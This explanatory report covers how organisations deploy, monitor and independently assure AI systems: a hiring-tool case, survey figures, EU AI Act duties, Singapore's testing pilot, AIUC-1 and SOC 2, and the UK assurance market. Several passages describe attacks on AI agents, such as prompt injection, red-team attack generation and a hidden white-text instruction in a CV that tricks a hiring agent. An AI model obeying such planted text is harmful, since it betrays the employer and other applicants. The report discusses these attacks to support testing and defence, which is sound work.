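Complaints reveal problems a deployer didn't think to measure. The company could say in every rejection email that software scored the application and that the applicant can ask a recruiter to reread it. About 19,500 people a year will get that email. If one in a hundred asks and each rereading takes 15 minutes, recruiters will spend about 49 hours a year on rereading. The lead keeps a record of how many rereadings changed the result, and for whom.

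Most people won't complain, and those who do may not be the ones the tool treats worst. So the analyst also produces a monthly sheet with the pass rates of men and women, the share of interviewees who came from temping agencies, the model's version number and the cut-off in force. Recording the cut-off is trivial and would have revealed that the manager had raised it.

The company should set its stopping rules before launch, before anyone has defended the tool to the board. It might agree to suspend the tool if the women's pass rate stays below four-fifths of the men's for two months running, or if the developer changes the model without notice. The AI lead can order a pause of a few days, and the director decides whether to end the contract. The company also needs enough recruiters to read the CVs without the tool. If it cuts the team from six to three because the tool saves so much time,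 the stopping rule is of little use because too few people are left to do that work.

### Which steps deployers skip

Surveys suggest that organisations are much more likely to write AI policies than to monitor their systems. The clearest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which reports its fourth survey of financial firms with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among those 105, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and only about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

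AI systems are harder to monitor when firms buy them from outside. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Limited transparency was named as a major constraint on using third-party AI by 34% of respondents. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in the regulators' previous survey, of 118 firms in 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood it. The two surveys covered different firms, so they don't establish a trend. Finance is also heavily regulated and has long checked its mathematical models, so the average British company probably monitors its AI less.

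American hospitals are the best case for judging the testing step. Nong and colleagues, in research published in the journal *Health Affairs* in 2025, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. In other words, for every 100 hospitals:

- 65 used predictive models
- about 40 had tested them locally for accuracy
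- about 29 had tested them locally for bias

That leaves about 25 in every 100 hospitals that used models without having checked their accuracy on local patients. The study covered 2,425 hospitals, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI health tools go untested in many U.S. hospitals*. Its data come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to MedTech Dive, so practice may have improved since. The answers were also self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick check.

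The differences between hospitals are more worrying than the averages. Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. But 79% of the hospitals that used models got some from the company that supplied their patient record software, as hospitals with Epic's sepsis model do. Paige Nong told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals buy such products "off the shelf" and that these may not suit their patients. The hospitals that most need to test models locally are therefore the least likely to do so. This matters in practice because Epic's newer model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals.

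Figures for other industries are weaker but similar. In a survey described in Jaeger's *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (2026), 38% of organisations tracked how their suppliers and other third parties use or govern AI, while more than half used AI themselves to vet third parties. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports that 92% of leaders trust their AI vendors, and that there is one governance post for every seven posts for people who build AI. Vanta sells compliance software and benefits if companies think they are understaffed, but its trust figure is at least consistent with what banks and hospitals report about checking.

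### Who does the job

People who do this work have titles such as responsible AI lead, head of AI ethics and chief ethics officer. techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation* (Buckley, 2025) is the fullest account of them in Britain. According to the paper, a working group of about 40 members of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, helped to produce it, so it is largely the profession's description of itself.

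On that description, practitioners spend their days "convening, translating and weighing tradeoffs". They write rules for using AI, review systems for bias, train colleagues and brief executives. They come from philosophy, law, computer science, compliance, business and the social sciences, and many say they created their own jobs after noticing a gap. Some started out in personnel departments or environmental and social policy teams, but practitioners now commonly report to a chief technology officer, chief data officer or head of AI governance.

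techUK says a practitioner should be able to read technical documents, analyse ethical dilemmas, understand the regulations, run consultations, manage projects and tell a good story. It accepts that nobody has deep expertise in all of these, and thinks the main skill is knowing when to bring in an expert. Many organisations therefore use what techUK calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central team coordinates experts in other departments. In Leeds, the AI lead is the only member of the central team.

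In many organisations, the person in charge of AI is probably a privacy officer with an extra task and fewer colleagues. In the IAPP's spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, as Fuelle and Sentinella report. In a later IAPP survey, 36% of respondents had AI duties, and 98% of those also worked on privacy, according to Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, so its surveys naturally reach many of them, but the overlap is still striking. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed over 1,800 people and found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people to five within a year.

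A privacy officer knows how to run an impact assessment and get answers from a supplier, which covers part of the AI lead's job. But a company can have a well-staffed governance team with no socio-technical expertise, and surveys of "AI governance" or "responsible AI" staff don't show whether anyone has watched a recruiter use a ranked list of candidates.

Training doesn't fill the gap either. Master's degrees in AI ethics and related subjects at British universities take between ten months and two years. The short courses that techUK lists take between 6 and 30 hours. The IAPP's takes 13 hours and prepares people for a certificate that the IAPP sells. One executive quoted by Fuelle and Sentinella says the certificate makes candidates stand out. Thirteen hours is enough to learn the vocabulary and the main laws, but learning how work gets done on a particular ward or in an office takes longer,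 and a general course can't teach it.

techUK identified three gaps in 2025: unclear roles, no established career path and no standard set of skills. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from June 2026, all three remained open, and there was still no professional body to set standards.

### Why they often lack authority

If an AI lead discovers that a hiring tool rejects good candidates, the head of recruitment may not want to hear it, having chosen the tool and promised the board shorter hiring times. The lead's test results are only advice unless she can delay the launch or take the matter to somebody who can.

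*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) reports from interviews with industry practitioners that organisations tended to act only when outsiders, such as journalists or regulators, pushed them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes how technology workers responsible for AI ethics struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their results were hard to express in the metrics that the companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern became a personal risk. Both studies are mostly about companies that build technology, so they may not describe a hospital or a warehouse company well. These deployers don't have the same kind of launch schedule, though their managers also have targets to meet.

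In the IAPP survey, only 10% of respondents listed a lack of board support among the obstacles to their work, but 35% said that nobody represented AI governance at senior levels. Asked about obstacles to reporting on AI governance, 61% named a lack of tangible metrics and 44% the lack of a clear mandate. Boards seem to approve of AI governance work in principle without deciding what the staff who do it have the authority to stop.

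Most respondents (64%) also called their AI governance budget insufficient, while 18% called it sufficient. Only 10 of 671 expected to need no additional staff in the following year, yet only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. This gap between stated need and recruitment is stronger evidence of a shortage than the budget complaints, because people rarely say their own field has too much money.

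A more senior title solves only part of the problem at best. About 38.5% of companies in one 2026 survey of executives had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier, according to JD Supra's *The State of AI*. But an officer whose main task is to spread AI through the company may be the person least likely to stop a deployment. techUK recommends giving the role a clear mandate and a direct line to the leadership. It also warns companies against creating the role to take the blame, and wants executives, developers and operational managers to stay accountable for their own decisions. The Leeds company could do this with a simple rule that the tool can't go live until the director has read and signed the test results.

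### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these steps legal duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications. The company in Leeds would fall under the Act only if it used the tool's output in the EU, for example to recruit for a warehouse in Rotterdam.

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the developer if it finds a serious risk. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and a deployer must tell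 people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

The word "authority" is the most useful one in the article, because it means that a company whose recruiters may not overrule the score has a legal problem as well as a practical one. The Act doesn't require anyone to ask whether the company needs AI in the first place. Monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use" could also be fairly limited if the developer's instructions lack detail.

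Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess how their use of AI could affect fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The article would cover Amsterdam's welfare department but not an ordinary employer such as the warehouse company.

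Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has required developers and deployers to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of the AI they use, taking into account the staff's training and the people the AI affects.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 26 and 27. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes, the "digital omnibus", which would postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest. It would also replace the literacy duty on companies with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Guides written in 2024 or 2025 give the original dates, so the Act as currently amended is the better source for planning.

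To prepare for the EU AI Act, some companies created full-time posts, while techUK found that others added the work to existing jobs. Either approach could satisfy Article 26, which specifies what the people in charge of oversight need but not which department they belong to.

### Is a separate role worth having?

The socio-technical role is vague largely because it is defined by values such as fairness and transparency. techUK more or less concedes the complaint that nobody can say what the role is, since it puts unclear definitions first in its list of gaps. The role is clearer when it is defined by what the person must produce, such as a test report by March and a sheet of figures every month, because a manager can then tell whether they have done it.

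The complaint that such staff slow everything down is more convincing. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that financial firms told the Bank of England their risk departments remain cautious about AI, and suggested that current methods of checking models may not be sustainable as AI and more autonomous systems spread. AI agents, which take actions as well as give advice, make this worse, because nobody can read a sample of every agent's work each month if a firm runs hundreds of them. Among the 105 firms in the Bank and FCA's full survey, 46% had agents that can act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.

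It makes sense to vary the effort by risk. A tool that summarises meetings might need an hour of the AI lead's time, while one that decides who gets an interview warrants the month of silent scoring. BCG does something similar by reserving senior executive review for high-risk uses. For agents, staff have to do more of the work in advance, by deciding which actions the agents may take at all. Some delay will remain, which is beneficial when the system is harmful.

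A third view is that engineers, lawyers and managers should do this work as part of their own jobs. This is mostly right about the work itself. Nearly every row in the Leeds table lists someone other than the AI lead, and techUK and BCG also rely on experts in several departments. Smaller organisations usually have no choice, and a part-time lead would probably be enough for the warehouse company.

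Problems also arise between departments. The analyst knows that the pass rates depend on the cut-off, the lawyer knows that the contract contains a four-fifths rule, and the manager knows that he has just raised the cut-off. Each does their job competently, but the company still breaches its own standard. Somebody has to be responsible for putting these facts together, whatever their title or other duties.

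Whether such staff improve results is much less certain. Fuelle and Sentinella write that hiring and empowering senior managers and executives appears to lead to fewer problems with AI. But their data can't show cause, because they come from a single survey in which people described their own organisations. Larger companies also tend to have both more senior staff and more mature programmes. The same report associates having a top executive in charge with less mature programmes, which seems to conflict with the first finding.

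The trial of the TREWS sepsis system doesn't settle the question either, because TREWS differed from Epic's model in more than the clinicians' involvement. Comparing hospitals that test their models with hospitals that don't would have a similar problem, because those that test tend to be richer and might have better results anyway.

A fair test of whether socio-technical staff improve outcomes would compare similar organisations with and without them, counting errors such as missed diagnoses or wrongly rejected applicants. None of the surveys of the profession includes such a comparison. A health system with twenty hospitals could appoint a local AI lead at ten randomly chosen hospitals, then compare how quickly the two groups treated sepsis over the following year.

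## What do outside assurance firms sell, and how do they work?

A deployer can hire an outside firm to do part of the Leeds AI lead's job, such as testing the tool on the company's own CVs. It can also buy a conclusion from people who neither built nor chose the tool, which its own staff can't supply. Sellers have many names for these services, partly for legal reasons. An executive at the accounting software company Caseware says in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that the company prefers "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term. The services are therefore easier to sort by what the firm examines than by name.

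### Four things a firm can examine

| What the firm examines | Typical service | What a good result shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system behaves | Testing, red-teaming, bias audit | This version did well on these inputs at these settings | Other inputs, later versions, what recruiters do with the scores |
| How the organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation has a working routine for handling AI risks | Any particular tool |
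| Controls over a period | SOC 2 examination | The listed controls worked during those months | Anything the controls don't cover, including the quality of the scores |
| Effects on people | Impact assessment | Somebody looked for likely harms and planned for them | Harms nobody foresaw, and safeguards nobody put in place |

Tests of behaviour vary the most. A firm can run a fixed set of questions, compare results across groups, or try to make the system misbehave (*red-teaming*). According to the UK government, a service sold by the British Standards Institution (BSI) assesses a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. BSI measures bias using the international standard ISO/IEC 24027 to keep the tests consistent and repeatable.

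Buyers can easily mistake a result about a model for a result about a product. A chatbot built on a language model with excellent scores can still fail once a company adds its own data and filters and users have long conversations with it, according to *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute.

Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so both the warehouse company and the developer could get one. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reads the documents and checks the design of the management system, then looks at how well it works in practice. In Leeds, the auditor might read the rule for changing a cut-off, then ask for the record of the last change. The auditor would then probably catch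 the manager who raised the cut-off, provided the company had such a rule. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. A company can keep it while knowingly using a mediocre tool, as long as it has recorded and properly accepted the risk.

In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) examination, a certified public accountant examines the internal controls of a company that provides services to others. SOC 2 covers security and related matters such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. One control at the CV tool's developer might be that two engineers must approve every change to the scoring model. The accountant picks 25 changes from the log and checks that each has both approvals. If an approval is missing, the report lists an exception. A clean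 report is evidence that no engineer changed the model alone, but two engineers may still have approved a change that made it worse.

Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that accounting firms also sell impact assessments, which examine how a deployment could affect different groups. Of the services on offer, these need the most socio-technical expertise, because the firm has to learn from recruiters and applicants who might lose out. They are also the hardest to check, since an assessment made before launch consists of predictions. The buyer should ask the firm to name the figures that would prove those predictions wrong, such as a fall in interviews for people from temping agencies.

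### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the warehouse company has used the CV tool for six months and hires its own assurance firm. The contract limits the assessment to version 4.2 of the tool, supervisor jobs, and the current cut-off. It excludes security and the interviews. The firm discloses that it has no other business with the developer, and its fee doesn't depend on the result.

The parties then agree on two criteria before anyone runs a test. The pass rate for women must be at least four-fifths of the rate for men. When the firm submits the same CV in two layouts, the two scores must be within five points of each other in at least 95% of cases.

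The next step is getting access. The warehouse company gives the firm six months of scores and a desk in the recruiting office. The developer provides a test account and an hour with an engineer, but refuses to share its training data.

The firm takes the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and finds that 100 men and 82 women passed. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.82, so the tool meets the first criterion. But so few people passed that the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.62 to 1.08 (a 95% confidence interval). Even with a full year's 20,000 applicants, half of them women, the same ratio would leave a range of 0.75 to 0.90. A report that gave only "0.82, pass" would be accurate but would leave out how uncertain the result is.

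To test the second criterion, the firm submits each of 400 CVs twice, once in a one-column layout and once in a two-column layout. The tool fails because the two scores differ by more than five points for 60 of the CVs (15%), and the two-column version nearly always scores lower.

The developer disputes this because its instructions say applicants should use a single column. The firm checks the warehouse company's job page, which doesn't mention columns. It keeps the finding but prints the developer's reply beside it. The developer then suggests treating two-column CVs as out of scope. The firm can refuse because the contract fixed the scope before the tests.

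Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks independence really matters at this point, because an assessor must be able to defend the evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the scope. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an American firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial reason to stress the independence of established firms. She is still right that developers can put pressure on assessors, and the pressure would be stronger in Leeds if the developer were paying.

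In its final report, the firm gives the version, dates, cut-off, criteria, both results and the range around 0.82, and states that the developer withheld its training data. Two months later the developer releases version 4.3, which reads columns properly. The firm reruns the 400 pairs and adds 200 new ones, in case the developer tuned the fix to CVs it had already seen. It also recalculates the pass rates, because a change in how the tool reads CVs can change everyone's score.

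### What testers lose when they can only ask questions

The firm in Leeds never saw inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an early and influential paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, argues that this makes an audit less rigorous. With *black-box* access, testers can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With *white-box* access, they can also examine the model's internal workings. The paper adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, data, documents and internal test results.

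Testers with black-box access find a failure only if they happen to submit an input that triggers it. Testers who can see the software's internals can calculate which small changes to a CV would move its score most, and so find weak points much faster. Black-box testing is also poor at revealing causes. If people from temping agencies get low scores, the training data may contain too few of them, or the software may be misreading short CVs. The two faults need different repairs, and the developer's documents might show which one is responsible. Testers using a test account also can't be sure that the version they are testing is the one the recruiters use.

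Partial access to an application's internals can help testers a lot. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends how to follow up each patient. The obvious test is to compare the final text with a doctor's answer. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes two more tests that the hospital's tester, Softserve, added in 2025. Softserve compared the facts the application had extracted with a correct list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what recommendation they implied.

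An application might count four polyps when the colonoscopy found three. If the guideline prescribes the same follow-up for both numbers, the recommendation will still be right, and a test of the recommendation alone will miss the error. Checking the extracted facts catches the miscount before a similar one leads to the wrong follow-up for another patient. Both extra tests used ordinary Python scripts, so they also made the result less dependent on an AI model's judgement.

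White-box access is less important to most deployers than the research on it might suggest. The warehouse company wants to know whether the tool finds good supervisors in Leeds, and it will learn more about that from its hiring records and a morning with the recruiters than from the model's internal numbers. Many deployers also rent a model from another company and have no internals to show. For them, the most useful things to offer an assurance firm are usually the settings, the logs and access to staff.

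Assurance firms told the UK government that lack of access to information was a barrier to their work. Clients may want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery of the product first, or not realise that their system poses risks. Some also don't know what information the firm needs and fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. That last fear is the easiest to address, and the government has asked a consortium to map what each type of service requires so that guidelines can set expectations at the start. Clients that don't recognise their system's risks are harder to help because they will see no reason to answer questions that would reveal them.

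### Singapore's pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot provides the best public account of how such tests go in practice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Some pairs found each other, and the foundation introduced others.

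The rules kept the tests close to real use by requiring that each application be live or about to go live, and that an outside firm test the whole application, not just its language model. All but one were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served the public.

AI Verify Foundation calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five of them, including the recruitment company MIND Interview, were developers that had made applications for client companies to use. Testing an application at its developer can't show what happens when a client uses it.

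The pairs chose their own risks and measures. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, in 15 of the 17 cases, followed by breaches of rules specific to the use and by unsafe content (nine each). Five of the pairings show how different the work could be:

| Organisation and tester | Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview, Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
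| Changi Airport, Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Chatbot for travellers | Refusing proper questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Standard Chartered, PwC | Draft emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy | Rate of invented or contradictory statements |
| Synapxe, AIDX | Health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points for how well it blocked forbidden requests |
| Tookitaki, Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates and amounts were present and correct |

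Measures with familiar names needed careful definition. A "faithfulness" score for a chatbot, for example, can mean that the source document supports each statement, or only that nothing in the document contradicts it. If a hospital leaflet doesn't mention alcohol, a chatbot that tells patients they may drink after the procedure would fail the first test and pass the second. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), an American advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. To address this, the pilot had an expert in the subject approve the definition of each measure.

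Many of the tests took the two teams 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At £100 an hour, for example, 50 to 100 hours would cost £5,000 to £10,000, which the Leeds company could probably afford. But the teams spent so much of the time deciding what to test that most testers ran only a few hundred cases.

A few hundred test cases are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 bad answers a day if it answers 10,000 questions daily. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. In an essay included in the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI puts the number at roughly 10,000, but that many prompts would have only a 63% chance of triggering such a failure even once.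 The higher number strengthens the essay's broader point that blind testing on this scale is impractical.

Finding or creating realistic test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Slow or limited connections to the application caused trouble in five cases. Confidentiality also caused trouble in five, sometimes by keeping testers from the data, the system's instructions or the application itself. In four cases testers could not trace what happened inside the application, and in another four they struggled to get enough of the experts' time. In three cases testers had trouble because the same input produced different answers.

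The organisers chose not to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to join, but it means the pilot can't show how many applications did badly or whether any improved. There is also no evidence that two firms would reach the same verdict on the same application. Participants wanted standards that would ensure such consistency, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but their results aren't comparable because PRISM Eval attacked it while Guardrails AI mostly simulated realistic travellers.

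A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). It added AI agents, data leakage and *prompt injection*, which is text that tricks an AI system into following an attacker's instructions (Siew, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, 2025).

AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* works more like a market than the pilot did. The organisers introduce deployers to testers, and the two sides agree on commercial terms, finish the work within three months and submit a case study for publication. Publication helps other deployers, but a company that expects bad results may stay out.

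AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The 30 probably include the pilot's 17, since the newest group had 13 pairs. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses, and impress.ai brought an AI agent for hiring. The minister in charge also announced a scheme to accredit testers, which participants in the pilot had asked for.

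### When AI does the testing

AI models already do much of the routine work. In the pilot they judged the answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the foundation gives both figures), and people reviewed answers in about as many cases. AI also wrote many of the questions. PRISM Eval used its own tool to generate thousands of attacks on the airport's chatbot, and Verify AI had a language model write questions for a road safety chatbot from the document the chatbot relied on. Writing questions from the document is quick, but it will mostly produce questions the document answers, and drivers may ask about something it leaves out.

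AI judges make large-scale testing affordable, but they make mistakes. Imagine that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. An AI judge catches 18 of the 20 but also marks 49 of the 980 good answers as wrong. A tester who trusts the judge will report 67 errors, more than three times the true number. An expert who rereads those 67 answers can correct the count to 18 without reading the other 933.

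Two errors remain among the 933, and they may be the dangerous ones. If the expert reads a random 100 of these answers, they have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of them. Most testers in the pilot therefore compared their AI judges extensively with human reviewers before relying on them. A judge may also share blind spots with the application if both use the same model or related ones. PwC, which sells testing tools built on AI judges, says it has not yet seen such bias in its own assessments.

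Cheap testing makes frequent retesting realistic, but it reduces the need for subject experts less than one might expect. A hospital that buys automated tests, for example, still needs a doctor to decide what counts as a wrong answer. In the pilot, experts had to choose the risks, approve the measures, label examples and check the judges, and AI Verify Foundation found that organisations underestimated how much of the experts' time this would take.

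### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that requires frequent retesting. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it with partners including the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to a specific AI system or product.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells AI customer service agents, lists six areas that the standard covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Certification typically takes 4 to 10 weeks, which includes setting the scope, collecting evidence, technical testing and the final audit report. LatticeFlow, one of the testing firms in Singapore's pilot, publishes a catalogue that includes some of the standard's controls. Control C009 requires qualified third parties to test "at least every three months" for harmful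 outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception. C010 requires outside testing for answers beyond the agent's intended scope.

Assurance testing can be extensive. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests on its agent platform aIQ Capture, covering hallucinations, prompt injection and other risks. Buyers can learn little from these counts unless they also know the pass mark and the number of failures.

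The certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the quarterly tests continue. Annual tests would be too infrequent for agents, because the company behind the underlying model may update it, attackers find new methods of attack, and the deployer connects the agent to more of its systems. An agent's mistakes also do more harm than those of a tool that only gives advice, because the agent can set off a chain of further actions before anyone notices. Even quarterly tests can miss versions of some products. If the developer updates its agent every two weeks, about six versions appear between tests, and outsiders may test only one of them. A deployer could ask for an extra test after any major change.

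In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification. They present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests.

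The two parts cover different weaknesses. Suppose the CV tool becomes an agent that reads CVs and sends out interview invitations. An applicant could add an instruction to invite her, in white text that a recruiter wouldn't see. AIUC-1 testers would try tricks like this. A SOC 2 accountant would check who can change the agent's settings and whether the developer keeps proper records of the changes. An agent could pass either check and fail the other. For example, it might resist every hidden instruction while a former employee still has the password to its settings.

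The combination is still in a pilot phase, so nobody can yet tell how well it works. The Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. SOC 2 is also changing, and the AICPA is taking comments on new criteria until mid-January. KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Some companies already hold the separate parts. Fieldguide, which makes software for audit firms, for example, has AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

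Many of the organisations that recommend AIUC-1 also make money from it. In an announcement by Schellman, AIUC says it offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. It also accredits the auditors. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, promotes AIUC-1 alongside ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI markets it in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop the standard and lists certified products in its registry. The joint offering gives the AICPA's members a new service to sell.

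This doesn't make the tests bad. If the insurance makes AIUC bear part of the cost when a certified agent fails, AIUC has a reason to keep the tests strict. But it also earns fees from every certificate, and would sell more certificates if the test were easier. A prospective buyer could ask AIUC how many agents have failed, and how many certificates it has withdrawn after a quarterly test.

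## How large is the AI assurance market, and what drives it?

The usual figures for the size of this market come from the British government. It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of those firms specialise in assurance. The government thinks the total could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, but this depends on a condition that it covers in only half a sentence.

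### What the British figures count

The estimates for 2024 first appeared in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, commissioned them from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier for AI assurance research, which ended in March 2024. If this contract paid for the estimates, as seems likely, the figures for 2024 mostly describe 2023 or earlier.

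The £1.01 billion is *gross value added* (GVA), meaning a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other companies. If an assurance firm charges £10,000 to test the CV tool and pays £2,000 for software and computing, it adds £8,000. GVA is therefore smaller than revenue, but *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), an article from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, reports the £1.01 billion as revenue. The GVA comes to about £80,000 for each of the 12,572 workers. For the whole British AI sector, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports £11.8 billion and 86,139 workers, or about £137,000 each.

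An annex by Frontier, rather than DSIT's main report, explains how the 524 AI assurance firms were counted. Frontier had earlier studied firms that check data, which also have no official industry category. According to the Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market*, the researchers used software to search more than two million British business websites for chosen keywords. If Frontier counted AI assurance firms in a similar way, the 524 could include a company that advertises "responsible AI" but has never tested a system.

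DSIT divides the 524 as follows:

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Companies that build AI are therefore the largest group. They know their own systems best, but members of the public in DSIT's focus groups didn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. The in-house adopters are presumably deployers that check their own systems, so they aren't third parties either.

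The 84 specialists account for £360 million of the £1.01 billion, an average of £4.3 million each. That is enough for about 53 workers at £80,000 per head. But DSIT describes the specialists as mostly microbusinesses and small or medium-sized firms, so a few of the larger ones probably account for much of the £360 million. Not all 84 sell an independent conclusion, since DSIT's definition also covers advice, training and software. The number of firms in Britain that mainly do what the assurance firm in Leeds did could be a few dozen.

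The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 mentions "over 524 companies" in the foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" a page later, without explaining the difference. Most likely, the 524 includes foreign companies that sell in Britain and the 161 does not. In that case, the specialists, whom DSIT also calls UK-based, make up about half of the 161. Excluding the developers and in-house adopters from the 524 doesn't explain the difference, because that leaves 266.

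### The projections for 2035

In 2024 DSIT projected that the UK's AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035, growing about 18.5% a year for eleven years. It assumed that growth would continue as it had over the previous five years. Frontier Economics, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, thinks this growth is possible even if many of today's barriers persist.

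Ten months later the roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion, which requires growth of about 30% a year. The only stated condition is that the "barriers to widespread AI adoption" are addressed, but the roadmap doesn't specify which barriers or how soon. The figure also seems to depend on companies buying more assurance as they use more AI. That is plausible, but it doesn't always happen, as the hospitals that never tested their models show.

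The £18.8 billion figure is closer to an ambition than a forecast. At today's output per worker, a market of that size would employ about 234,000 people, nearly three times as many as the whole British AI sector had in 2024, and assurance firms already struggle to hire. Automated testing would reduce the number of people they need, but it would probably also lower the price of a test, and so the value of the market.

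Even current demand is uncertain. DSIT estimates the gap between the market's turnover and what buyers might be willing to spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

DSIT found that Britain's AI assurance market is larger, relative to GDP, than those of the United States, Germany and France, but its report doesn't give the size of the other three markets, which makes the comparison hard to use. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so the claim would be true even if the American market were seven times the size of Britain's.

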